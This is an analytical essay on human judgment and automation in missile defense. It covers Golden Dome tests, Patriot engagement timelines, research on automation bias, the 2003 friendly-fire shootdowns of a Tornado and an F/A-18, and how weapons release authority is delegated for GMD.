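The first trials of Golden Dome's command-and-control software tested whether the network could connect sensors to weapons. A consortium of nine companies gave a live demonstration early in 2026. General Guetlein, who runs the program, said it showed that the new network was "comparable" to existing Army and Missile Defense Agency systems, but he didn't say what the comparison measured (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*).

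The program had completed two larger tests by August, including one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the program's vice director, said the tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, and to strain the network over longer distances than before (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). The public accounts don't include response times, false alarm rates or results for the operators.

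Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that a system using directed energy had "autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" every threat in a June test, probably the one at White Sands. But the targets were drones and cruise missiles, according to The Debrief's *Golden Dome Advances with Deployment of New Counter-Missile Capability* (2026). The test provides little evidence about decision time against ballistic missiles, and none about whether a person could have approved the shots in time. Guetlein called the White Sands test "a fraction" of what the program must do by 2028, according to Aerospace America's *Guetlein Golden Dome has first operational site and completed two tests* (2026).

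Guetlein wants operators to be able to choose how much of the process to automate, from none to all of it, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). A later trial could measure the human contribution by running the same simulated attack at each setting, with some false tracks included, and counting the missiles that got through and the shots fired at false tracks. Without such a comparison, a successful automatic engagement doesn't show that automation was necessary.

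### Patriot crews and the order of evidence

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), an MIT student project, gives approximate times for the steps in a Patriot engagement. Detecting the launch takes about 20 seconds, with help from other sensors. The officer, helped by an assistant, then needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify the launch, check where the missile will land and identify it. Selecting a launcher and loading data into the interceptor takes another 20 seconds.

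These times are too long for the unwarned Patriot crew in the earlier example, which has to launch within 20 seconds of first seeing the missile. A crew cued to look farther out has 45 seconds from first sight to the last useful launch. The two equipment steps would use 40 seconds and leave 5 for identification, half of Bertuccelli's minimum. With THAAD's track, the crew has 150 seconds, enough for the equipment steps and a full minute of identification, with 50 seconds to spare. The equipment steps may be faster now, or may partly overlap, but the comparison suggests that a crew needs an early track to do the checks its procedure requires.

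More time doesn't guarantee a consistent judgment. In *Research with Patriot Air Defense Officers*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues (1996) asked trained officers to identify aircraft on a simulated Patriot display. They found that the order in which officers received the same facts could change their judgment. Officers may therefore respond differently to an aircraft that first appears hostile and then does something reassuring than to one that does the same things in reverse order.

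The experiment involved aircraft, which give an officer more to interpret than a falling warhead does because they can answer a radio query, follow a safe corridor or turn away. The result still matters for missile defense, because sensors report at different times. If a satellite warning arrives before a doubtful radar track, the crew may read the track as confirmation. An officer who has ten seconds rather than a few minutes can't go back over the evidence and has to act on it in the order it came.

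### When the computer is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. It can lead a person to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or to follow a recommendation that other evidence contradicts. A missile defense crew could ignore a real missile that the software classified as harmless, or fire at a false track.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both kinds of error with students in a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the computer failed to flag an event, students who had it missed the event 41 percent of the time, while those without it missed the same events 3 percent of the time. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65 percent of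 cases, even though accurate instruments showed it was wrong.

Experienced professionals also had this problem. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, gave airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine. The pilots shut the engine down. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. This is a serious problem for any procedure that relies on a crew checking a second source, because people may believe they made a check when they didn't.

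*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) describes the closest of these experiments to a decision to fire. Eighteen participants matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. In some trials the computer only organized the information, and in others it recommended what to do. It was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time.

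Participants decided faster with the computer's help than without it when the computer was right, but their accuracy fell when it was wrong. Wrong recommendations did more damage than wrongly organized information when the computer was more reliable, while both did damage when it was less reliable. The researchers concluded that if designers can't guarantee correct recommendations, they should give people tools to inspect the underlying data.

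That advice has a drawback in missile defense, because inspecting data takes time. An operator can read a display showing "ballistic missile, engage" at a glance. A display that shows the track's speed, its predicted impact point and which sensors give matching data may take 20 seconds to read. A THAAD crew usually has enough time for that, unlike a Patriot crew that gets no warning.

The experiments don't show that people should distrust the computer in general. If the computer is right 99 times out of 100 and a hurried person is right 90 times out of 100, someone who always follows the computer will make fewer mistakes than someone who overrules it on every hunch. Human approval improves the result only if the person can catch some of the computer's errors without rejecting too many of its correct recommendations.

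### What a person can add in the time available

Bertuccelli asked why Patriot crews stayed in automatic mode even when they knew the radar could show false targets. Part of the answer may be the stakes. He estimated that failing to stop a missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. A crew that wants to minimize expected deaths should fire when

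p × M > (1 − p) × A

where p is the probability that the target is a real missile, M is the number of people it would kill, and A is the number who would die if the target is really a friendly aircraft. With M = 1,000 and A = 10, the crew should fire whenever p is above about 1 percent.

Checks therefore have to be very accurate to change the decision. Suppose the crew initially thinks a track is equally likely to be real or false, and each check is right 90 percent of the time. If one check indicates a false track, the probability of a real missile falls from 50 percent to 10 percent, and the crew should still fire. A second independent check with the same result lowers it to 1.2 percent, which is still slightly too high to hold fire. The crew should hold fire only after a third such check, which lowers the probability to about 0.1 percent.

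In ten seconds, a person can do little more than approve the shot or stop one that is obviously wrong, such as a shot at an aircraft the crew was already talking to. Justifying a decision to hold fire takes three checks, or 30 seconds if each takes ten. The crew could compare the track with a satellite warning, look at its history and ask another battery whether its radar detects the same object. These checks help only if they are independent, because displays that all draw on the same faulty radar would repeat its error.

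With several minutes, people can question how the software has framed the decision. A GMD crew could find out whether a country has announced a space launch, whether a sensor has been giving false reports, or whether a real missile is heading for empty ocean. A commander could also weigh political information that radar can't provide. This ability is the strongest argument for keeping a person in midcourse decisions, although neither the flight tests nor the laboratory experiments have tested how well people make these judgments.

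The 1 percent threshold also depends on who a mistake would harm. It falls if the incoming missile may carry a nuclear weapon. If the suspect object may be an airliner with 200 people on board, the threshold rises to about 17 percent with M still at 1,000, and a single check that indicates a false track would be enough to hold fire. Commanders can therefore make human review more useful by telling crews before an attack which mistakes matter most.

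### Whether training helps

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow the computer's wrong recommendations, but no less likely to miss events when it gave no warning. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone, a discouraging result for Patriot, which also uses two-person crews.

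Letting people see an automated aid fail may work better than warning them that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Participants who saw the computer fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but some still followed false advice.

Patriot training in the early 2000s apparently lacked this kind of practice, since Bertuccelli reported that console simulators didn't prepare crews for false targets. Adding false targets would be inexpensive, but it's harder to decide how many to add. If half the tracks in a simulator are false, crews may learn to hesitate, and in a 10-second window hesitation can be as harmful as a wrong approval. Trainers could limit this hesitation by scoring crews on missed missiles as well as mistaken shots.

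General knowledge of AI also seems to affect how much people rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the over-reliance leveled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not apply to soldiers who have used one system for years.

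The length of the watch is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. Participants see many events in an hour and expect some of them to be tricks. Members of a GMD crew may spend their careers without seeing an attack, so they have little chance to learn from real events when their software is wrong. Long quiet periods could make a crew slow to believe a real warning, or so used to correct software that it approves a false one. Fear of letting a warhead through could also push a crew to fire, or fear of starting a crisis could make it wait. Frequent unannounced drills on the crew's own consoles during ordinary shifts would come closer to these conditions than an hour in a laboratory.

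## Decisions made in combat by Patriot and other crews

US Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). The other two were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and the shots killed three airmen. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led a study of why the operators hadn't caught the errors. Both shots are unusually well documented because of his work and the official inquiries.

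### Nine missiles and two aircraft

The crews did well against the missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that they engaged all nine that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Other sensors confirmed eight of the intercepts, and the board judged the ninth a probable success. Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, quotes a US Central Command spokesperson as saying that Patriot units didn't fire at six other missiles because of where they were going to land. The board also counted about 41,000 coalition flights, which gives a rough scorecard:

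| What was in the air | Patriot fired | Patriot held fire |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles threatening a defended area | 9 | 0 |
| Other ballistic missiles | 0 | 6 |
| Coalition flights | 2 | about 41,000 |

The two mistakes made up 18 percent of the engagements, but there was only about one for every 20,000 coalition flights. Coalition flights outnumbered the nine missiles by more than 4,500 to one, so even a very rare error could account for a large share of the engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 such missiles and the crews had made the same two mistakes, those mistakes would have made up 0.2 percent of the engagements.

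The board described Patriot's operation in Iraq as "largely automatic", which it thought would suit heavy missile attacks. Iraq never mounted such an attack, as the nine missiles came over 30 days and the United States had deployed up to 40 batteries. A crew might have had only seconds to judge a particular track, but it didn't face so many tracks at once that it couldn't judge each one.

### Where the automatic mode came from

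Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires an operator to authorize each engagement, while its automatic mode doesn't. In either mode, the operator can abort an interceptor in flight (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017).

Hawley began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He saw semi-automatic mode as a modest advance on the Army's previous air defense system and automatic mode as a much bigger change. When he asked where the automatic mode's logic came from, an engineer at the prime contractor told him the designers had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational US system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard had permission to begin an engagement, its computer mostly fought the battle by itself. Hawley considers that reasonable for a system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space.

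Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more objects can be confused with a missile. Automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence individual decisions without stopping the rest of the process. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft, because its software handled unusual or ambiguous tracks badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The mode remained in the system because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War attacks.

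In 1991, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. Hawley accepts that defense against ballistic missiles needs more automation than semi-automatic mode provides, because the details of an engagement are too complex and too fast for an operator to manage directly. This is a good reason to let a computer calculate the intercept and prepare the launch, but a weaker reason to let it fire without approval, since a person may still have time to say yes or no.

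### The Tornado

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. on March 23. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly toward the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew launched an interceptor in self-defense, as its rules allowed.

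The interceptor was a PAC-2, an older type designed to explode near its target, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). It struck the Tornado at an altitude of about 5.5 km and killed both crew members.

Several problems had combined. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world and was so broad that a jet descending to land could match it. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. A second, unencrypted IFF mode might have identified the aircraft, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes for it. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery.

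The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the contributing factors, meaning that the battery was isolated from other units, not that it was in automatic mode. The summary doesn't specify the mode, but it describes the crew deciding whether to engage and then launching, which suggests that a person ordered the shot.

Accounts also differ on what the crew saw. CBS-11, a Dallas television station with a reporter among Patriot units, reported that both downed aircraft had appeared on Patriot displays as ballistic missiles. The British inquiry's account of the Tornado is probably more reliable, because its investigators had witness statements from British and American personnel.

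The most important disagreement is about decision time. The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, while Hawley's 2007 report puts the decision timeline at less than 10 seconds. Neither source specifies the point from which it measures. Both figures could be right if the crew had a minute available and fired within the first 10 seconds.

That reading fits the inquiry's other findings. The inquiry found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been the simplest check available and required no extra equipment.

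The British inquiry's figure of a minute is better evidence of how much time the crew had than Hawley's figure of less than 10 seconds, because the inquiry was investigating this particular shot and treated the crew's haste as a cause. Hawley read documents from the American inquiries, so his figure deserves some weight, but he gives it in passing while discussing how quickly crews have to engage ballistic missiles. If the crew had less than 10 seconds, the lack of time would explain much of the mistake, but a minute is six times the decision window of the unwarned Patriot crew in the earlier calculation.

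Central Command's investigation blamed the IFF failure for the misidentification and found no negligence by the crew. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that nobody faced charges or discipline.

### The F/A-18

The next day, March 24, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto his aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The missile disabled the battery but injured no one. The pilot apparently thought the radar belonged to an Iraqi air defense system.

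Navy Lieutenant Nathan White also listed avoiding Patriot missiles among his main concerns in his last email home, UPI (2003) reported. On April 2, a Patriot battery shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala as he flew back to his aircraft carrier.

Patriot commanders changed their procedures after the loss of the Tornado. They left the system in automatic mode but ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The software could then select a target, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley believes the commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system engaged it.

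According to Central Command's account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery then mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading toward the battery and the troops it was protecting. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the track was a missile. The command center then ordered the launch of two interceptors, according to the Post.

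Hawley describes the order differently. He writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command center, told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know about the setting or forgot it under pressure.

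The Post's account implies that a person approved the shot after misidentifying the target, while Hawley's implies that nobody knowingly gave the order to fire. A contemporary news report reproduced in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* supports Hawley's account. It quotes Central Command as saying that the center ordered the battery "to launch status", that two interceptors then launched, and that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining that status.

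The standby procedure was meant to put a human in the loop, and technically it did, since the battery couldn't fire until a person acted. It failed because that person misunderstood what the action meant. A separate command to fire, with its own wording and switch, would probably have prevented this mistake while adding a few seconds.

What the radars detected is also uncertain. Hawley writes that radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track. The battery launched PAC-3 interceptors, which use their own radar to find a target and destroy it by direct impact. In his account, an interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's aircraft instead. In Central Command's version, the operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, but this doesn't explain how they confused two objects that move so differently.

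Postol's theory that neighboring Patriot radars confused each other would explain why the second battery appeared to confirm the track. If so, its report may not have been an independent check. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had too little contact with other units, but the crews involved in the F/A-18 shootdown may have shared the same error even though they were in contact.

The Post's article gives no figure for how long the operators had. White had very little time to escape. His father told CBS News in *The Patriot Flawed?* that the Navy thought it was over within about four seconds.

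The Army's board of inquiry thought the tactical director should have stopped the engagement after the launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this unfair because the board judged the decision using information the director didn't have. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted. The disagreement is partly about how much to rely on an operator to stop an engagement while the interceptor is in flight. An operator who has just ordered a launch, or just discovered an accidental one, has only seconds to do so.

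### Training and trust

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the Army had created most of the problem long before operators had to make a decision in combat.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army initially claimed that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, then reduced the number to 24. A congressional study found good evidence for four at most, according to the Los Angeles Times. Hawley argues that the Army's confidence after the war led it to rely too much on automatic mode and to reduce the training and experience of the people supervising it. One Patriot officer, quoted in slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), said the system "can shoot down anything that flies".

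The Army had reasons to be more careful. Operational tests repeatedly showed that the software could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that this information wasn't incorporated into operator training or tactics. CBS News reported friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, a Patriot unit would have shot down a formation of four F-16s if its missiles had been real.

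Crews trained mainly on routine drills. They learned to complete the steps quickly and correctly, and the Army assessed them on those steps, but they had little practice in deciding whether the computer was wrong. The Army also often put inexperienced soldiers in important positions. Its board of inquiry called Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

In Hawley's view, an automated system supervised by a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. The operators can approve or stop a shot, but they have no good basis for disagreeing with the computer. Laboratory experiments on automation bias found that students and airline pilots also tended to defer to automated recommendations. An extra minute wouldn't necessarily help a poorly trained crew, since it might approve the same recommendation later.

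However, trusting the computer may also have helped crews hit nine missiles out of nine. They had less time to act because Iraq's missiles had short ranges and because, as the Defense Science Board notes, the coalition wanted to intercept them at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons. A more skeptical crew might have saved the Tornado, but it might also have let a missile through. The inquiries explain the two mistakes but do not measure that risk.

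The number of false tracks makes the choice harder. CBS-11 reported that Patriot units had seen hundreds of false missile tracks. With 15 real missiles and an assumed 300 false tracks, only about one missile track in 20 would have been real. Under the earlier rule for minimizing expected deaths, a crew that feared a chemical attack on hundreds of people should still have fired at those odds. But if the missile would kill about 20 people and a mistake would kill a two-person aircrew, the crew should fire only if the chance that the track is real is greater than one in 11.

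Many false tracks were brief, and according to CBS News, the computers usually corrected them without help. A crew with a few seconds to wait could therefore avoid many of the errors. Hawley's argument is strongest for the Tornado, where the crew apparently had a minute. It is weaker when a crew really has only 10 seconds, because even a well-trained crew would then have to accept most of the computer's output.

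The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked the second set of IFF codes and a direct link to headquarters, and skepticism wouldn't have supplied either. But a skeptical crew could have waited for the track to change or radioed the neighboring battery. The Army hadn't taught its crews to look for reasons to hold fire.

### What commanders and the Army changed

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging any target, even in self-defense, without specific authorization from an Air Force controller. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to request permission and receive an answer. The Patriot units launched no more interceptors, but Iraq also fired no more missiles at them, so the restriction was never tested.

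The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted the Pentagon to fix the encrypted IFF mode, which it said had already performed poorly in many exercises, and to create safe return corridors for aircraft. These last two changes would reduce the number of friendly aircraft that look like threats, whichever mode the system was in, without using any of the crew's decision time.

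The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps its most important change. It added oversight of decisions to engage, included cases like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators to question the computer's classification of a track. It also tested a new fire coordination center at battalion level, similar to the combat information center on an Aegis ship. The Army wanted to give a larger team a fuller picture of the airspace instead of relying on two people in a van. The developers still had to show that the larger team could decide quickly enough.

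The results were mixed. During an operational test of new Patriot software in 2006, crews still made friendly-fire errors like those of 2003. Hawley found that the training before the test hadn't brought them up to the required standard. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when crews met situations they hadn't practiced. The Army had added new material to its courses without making them much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became experts.

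### Iranian missiles and later friendly-fire losses

Crews have since intercepted many more ballistic missiles. Ukraine has used Patriot against Russian missiles since 2023, and American and Israeli crews have used SM-3, Arrow, THAAD and Patriot against Iranian ones. But the number of intercepts is weak evidence of how much control people had, because a crew can succeed either by approving each shot or by supervising an automatic system. To show how much control a crew had, an account of an intercept needs to include the time available, the system's operating mode or the person who approved the shot.

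General Caine's account of the June 2025 attack on Al Udeid air base in Qatar implies, as estimated earlier, that the Patriot crews had about 80 seconds to decide. President Trump said that Iran had fired 14 missiles. A single crew judging all 14 one at a time would have had less than six seconds for each, but American and Qatari crews shared the work. Caine also said the oldest American soldier in the group was a 28-year-old captain, so Hawley's concern about experience is relevant to recent combat, however much authority those soldiers had.

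A Navy case from December 2024 has a fuller public record, though it involved suspected cruise missiles rather than ballistic ones. The cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18s returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship missiles. It shot down one and narrowly missed the other, according to Task & Purpose. The ship also tracked a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire at it.

The crew was under pressure because Yemen's Houthi forces had fired drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the strike group earlier than the crew expected, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had been in the area for four days, and investigators found that important systems had been failing for weeks, Marine Corps Times (2025) reported. As in 2003, the people making the decision had incomplete information and a strong reason to expect missiles.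 The case is evidence that human judgment can fail in this setting, but it doesn't show whether more automation would have helped or hurt.

On March 1, 2026, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. New Lines Magazine presented the incident as a warning about AI systems and recalled the Patriot cases of 2003.

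The cause now looks different. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter jet shot down the F-15Es. Air Data News notes that neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait's defense ministry had confirmed which weapon was responsible. If the Journal's sources are right, the incident does not directly bear on automatic missile defense.

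No missile defense crew was involved when the United States lost an F-16 in the Middle East on December 4. The military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026).

### The GMD alert of July 2006

No GMD crew has fired an interceptor in combat. Crews came closest in the summer of 2006, when North Korea prepared to launch a Taepodong-2, a long-range missile it had never flown. The United States moved GMD from testing to operational status in June, so its crews were ready to fire when North Korea launched the missile on July 4, US time.

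The missile failed about 40 seconds into its flight, more than five minutes before a GMD crew in the Boston example would have a firing solution, so the crews never had a target to judge.

The alert shows that a crew can have weeks of warning before a launch from a fixed site, because the United States watched North Korea's preparations. Commanders could use those weeks to check their equipment, agree on what would count as an attack and decide what to do about a failed or harmless launch. A surprise launch from a mobile vehicle would give them none of that time. The episode suggests that people can prepare a midcourse decision in advance, but it is no evidence of how well they would make one under attack.

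### Why the combat record is incomplete

Friendly-fire deaths lead to investigations that describe the crew's training, equipment and errors in detail. Correct decisions to fire rarely get the same attention, and correct decisions to hold fire may leave no public record because there is no wreckage to examine.

One such case in 2003 became public only because a reporter, Robert Riggs, was present. He told CBS News that operators in a Patriot command post were staring at their screens when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting at them not to shoot. If the technician was right, a person outside the crew prevented a third mistaken launch. There may have been other cases like it, and some crews may have caught the computer's errors without help.

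Official records can omit the computer's errors too. CBS-11 reported that the Army's published account of Patriot's performance didn't mention the hundreds of false tracks. The Defense Science Board released a short summary of its findings and kept the full report classified. CENTCOM's first announcement about the Gettysburg mentioned only the aircraft the ship had shot down. The Navy disclosed the near miss about a year later, when it released its investigation.

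Because investigations leave out the cases in which human supervisors succeeded, a reader who sees only those reports may conclude that supervisors nearly always fail. Announcements of successful intercepts leave out the false tracks, which can make the software seem nearly always right to someone who reads nothing else.

Crews also have good reasons to keep their mode settings secret. An enemy who knew a battery was in automatic mode could try to make it waste interceptors on objects that resembled missiles. If the enemy knew a person had to approve every shot, it could send more missiles than that person could judge. CENTCOM (2026) announced in June that Iran had fired seven ballistic missiles toward Kuwait and Bahrain and that US forces had intercepted multiple missiles. To compare human and automatic decisions, an analyst would also need the mode and decision time for each engagement,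 including those in which a crew correctly did nothing.

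## Who may authorize an intercept, and how early

A crew with 15 minutes to decide can still miss its deadline if it can't reach the one person allowed to order an interceptor launch. Governments therefore delegate weapons release authority before any attack. Who receives that authority, and on what conditions, determines how much people still have to decide once a missile is in the air.

### From the President to the crews

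In the United States, the authority to fire GMD's interceptors originates with the President. According to *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense* (Hensley, Caviness and colleagues, 2015), the President had delegated it to Northern Command, the military headquarters responsible for defending North America. The delegation did not include Strategic Command, although it coordinated missile defense plans worldwide.

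Northern Command probably still holds weapons release authority in 2026. It did during the 2007 flight test and in 2015, and the U.S. Army's 2023 manual assigns it to direct engagements against missiles aimed at the United States and its territories. But the manual doesn't specify who holds weapons release authority, and a President could transfer it without making the order public.

The delegation doesn't let GMD's crews fire whenever they see fit. They first have to ask for "weapons free" status, which allows a weapon to fire, and a grant covers only the current threat. This is how the manual divides the work:

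| Step | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate weapons release authority | President | Before an attack |
| Set the rules of engagement and priorities | Head of Northern Command | Before an attack |
| Check that the missile meets the criteria for engagement | Crews and Northern Command | After launch |
| Request weapons free status | Director of the fire control crew | After launch |
| Grant it for this threat | Holder of weapons release authority | After launch |
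| Pass the order to the crew directing the battle | Missile defense officer at Northern Command | After launch |
| Start an engagement for each threat | Crew at the fire direction center | After launch |

The U.S. Army describes this arrangement as centralized authorization and decentralized execution. Once the crew makes interceptors available, the fire control software carries out the engagement plan automatically. The manual also requires trained people to control the release of interceptors, so that the software can't launch one by itself. People therefore make their decision at the start of the automated part of the engagement.

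A missile's target determines which commander is in charge. Northern Command leads the defense of Hawaii and Guam as well as the mainland, but a missile aimed at an American base in Japan would be Indo-Pacific Command's responsibility. While the missile's engines are still burning, its target may be uncertain, so it may also be unclear which commander is responsible. The Army's solution is to settle every command relationship in advance, because there won't be time during an attack. If a forward radar or Aegis ship has to serve both commands at once, homeland defense takes priority.

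### What remains to be decided

Someone still has to determine whether the launch is a threat. Hensley and colleagues thought a satellite detecting the launch might be the first sign of a North Korean attack, because mobile launchers are hard to find beforehand. They wanted Northern Command to have its own intelligence team watching North Korea's long-range missiles, partly because other commands would prioritize threats on the Korean peninsula. A commander who already knows that North Korea has been preparing a satellite launch, for example, has less to find out after liftoff.

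The commander then has to decide whether to engage, though the wording of the U.S. Army manual leaves some doubt about how free this choice is. Under the manual, the holder of the authority "authorizes weapons free" once someone has determined that the missile meets the criteria. Read literally, this makes the authorization almost a formality. But subordinate commanders should also be given the authority to adapt when events don't unfold as planned, according to the manual. A commander who doubted a track that met every criterion could cite that passage as a reason to wait.

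The software starts with the commander's preferred settings, including how many interceptors to fire at each threat and how many to hold in reserve. Operators can change these settings at any time during the battle.

Suppose a commander holds 12 of GMD's 44 interceptors in reserve and has 32 to use. With the 55 percent hit rate from flight tests, and assuming that each shot is independent, the expected number of warheads that get through is:

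| Warheads in the attack | Four interceptors per warhead | Two interceptors per warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 8.3 | 3.2 |

Firing four interceptors at each warhead is better if only eight warheads are coming, but firing two at each is much better if there are 16. When the first missiles appear, the commander may not know how many will follow. A computer can do the arithmetic, but the answer depends on a guess about the enemy's plans and on whether some of the cities under attack matter more than others. Political leaders would presumably want to settle the question about cities in advance.

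### Time for a commander and time for a cabinet

Hensley and colleagues wrote that the decision to engage has to come "within minutes of a launch". They put an intercontinental missile's whole flight at less than 30 minutes, but a missile aimed at Boston would take about 10 minutes longer, so they overstate the time pressure in that case. Their description is still reasonable for attacks over shorter distances.

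To see what delegation gains, suppose that a commander who already holds the authority takes one minute to decide after the first firing solution. Without delegation, suppose that officials learn of the launch at minute 1, need six minutes to get the President and senior advisers on a call, and then talk for three minutes. Their decision comes at minute 10. These delays are invented, but the launch deadlines come from the earlier midcourse calculations:

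| Engagement | Last useful launch | Time to spare, commander decides | Time to spare, conference decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile to Boston, interceptor in Alaska | Minute 21 | 14 min | 11 min |
| Missile to Hawaii, interceptor in Alaska | Minute 14 | 7 min | 4 min |
| 1,500 km missile, ship near the target | Minute 8 | 4 min | None; 2 min too late |

A President could therefore take part in the decision to defend Boston if the call went smoothly and one round of shots was enough. But if the crew reserves two minutes to decide on a second shot, the first interceptor has to launch by about minute 9, before the conference has finished.

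The President may also be asleep, in transit or cut off by an attack on communications when the call is made. If there were a 10 percent chance of failing to get an answer in time, GMD would be useless in a tenth of attacks, however good its interceptors were. Delegation removes that risk but gives a general a decision with enormous political consequences.

The two arrangements can also be combined. The commander could hold the authority while officials set up the call, and the President could stop the launch if there was time. The commander would then be the human in the loop, and the President would be like a human on the loop, since the engagement would go ahead unless the President stopped it.

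### Permission before launch in the boost phase

A boost-phase intercept would leave no time for a conference. The Hwasong-15's engines burn out less than five minutes after launch, about five minutes before the conference in the example reaches a decision. The National Research Council concluded in 2012 that the President or Secretary of Defense would have to give a local commander of surface-based interceptors permission in advance.

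The Pentagon planned to do this with the Kinetic Energy Interceptor, a fast ground-based missile that the Missile Defense Agency began developing in 2002. Each unit, with ten mobile launchers, would have stayed in the United States until a crisis, then flown to the region and set up in about three hours. Its commander would have received rules of engagement from a higher headquarters, and those rules would have had to include weapons free status whenever the military expected combat.

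Satellites would have reported an enemy missile launch directly to the unit, whose command system would then have assessed and classified the missile and launched an interceptor. The National Research Council's description doesn't include a step in which the commander approves the shot, although the committee compared the procedure to those of existing Army and Navy defenses, in which people can approve each engagement. Permission would therefore have come early, but it is unclear from the public account whether a person or a computer would have acted on it.

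"Weapons free" thus covers very different arrangements. In GMD, the commander grants it after a launch and for a particular threat, whereas for the Kinetic Energy Interceptor it would have been in force before any launch.

The Pentagon canceled the program in 2009, shortly before the booster's first planned flight test, apparently for reasons unrelated to the firing rules. The projected cost had grown from $4.6 billion to $8.9 billion, and the Missile Defense Agency said the system no longer fit its strategy.

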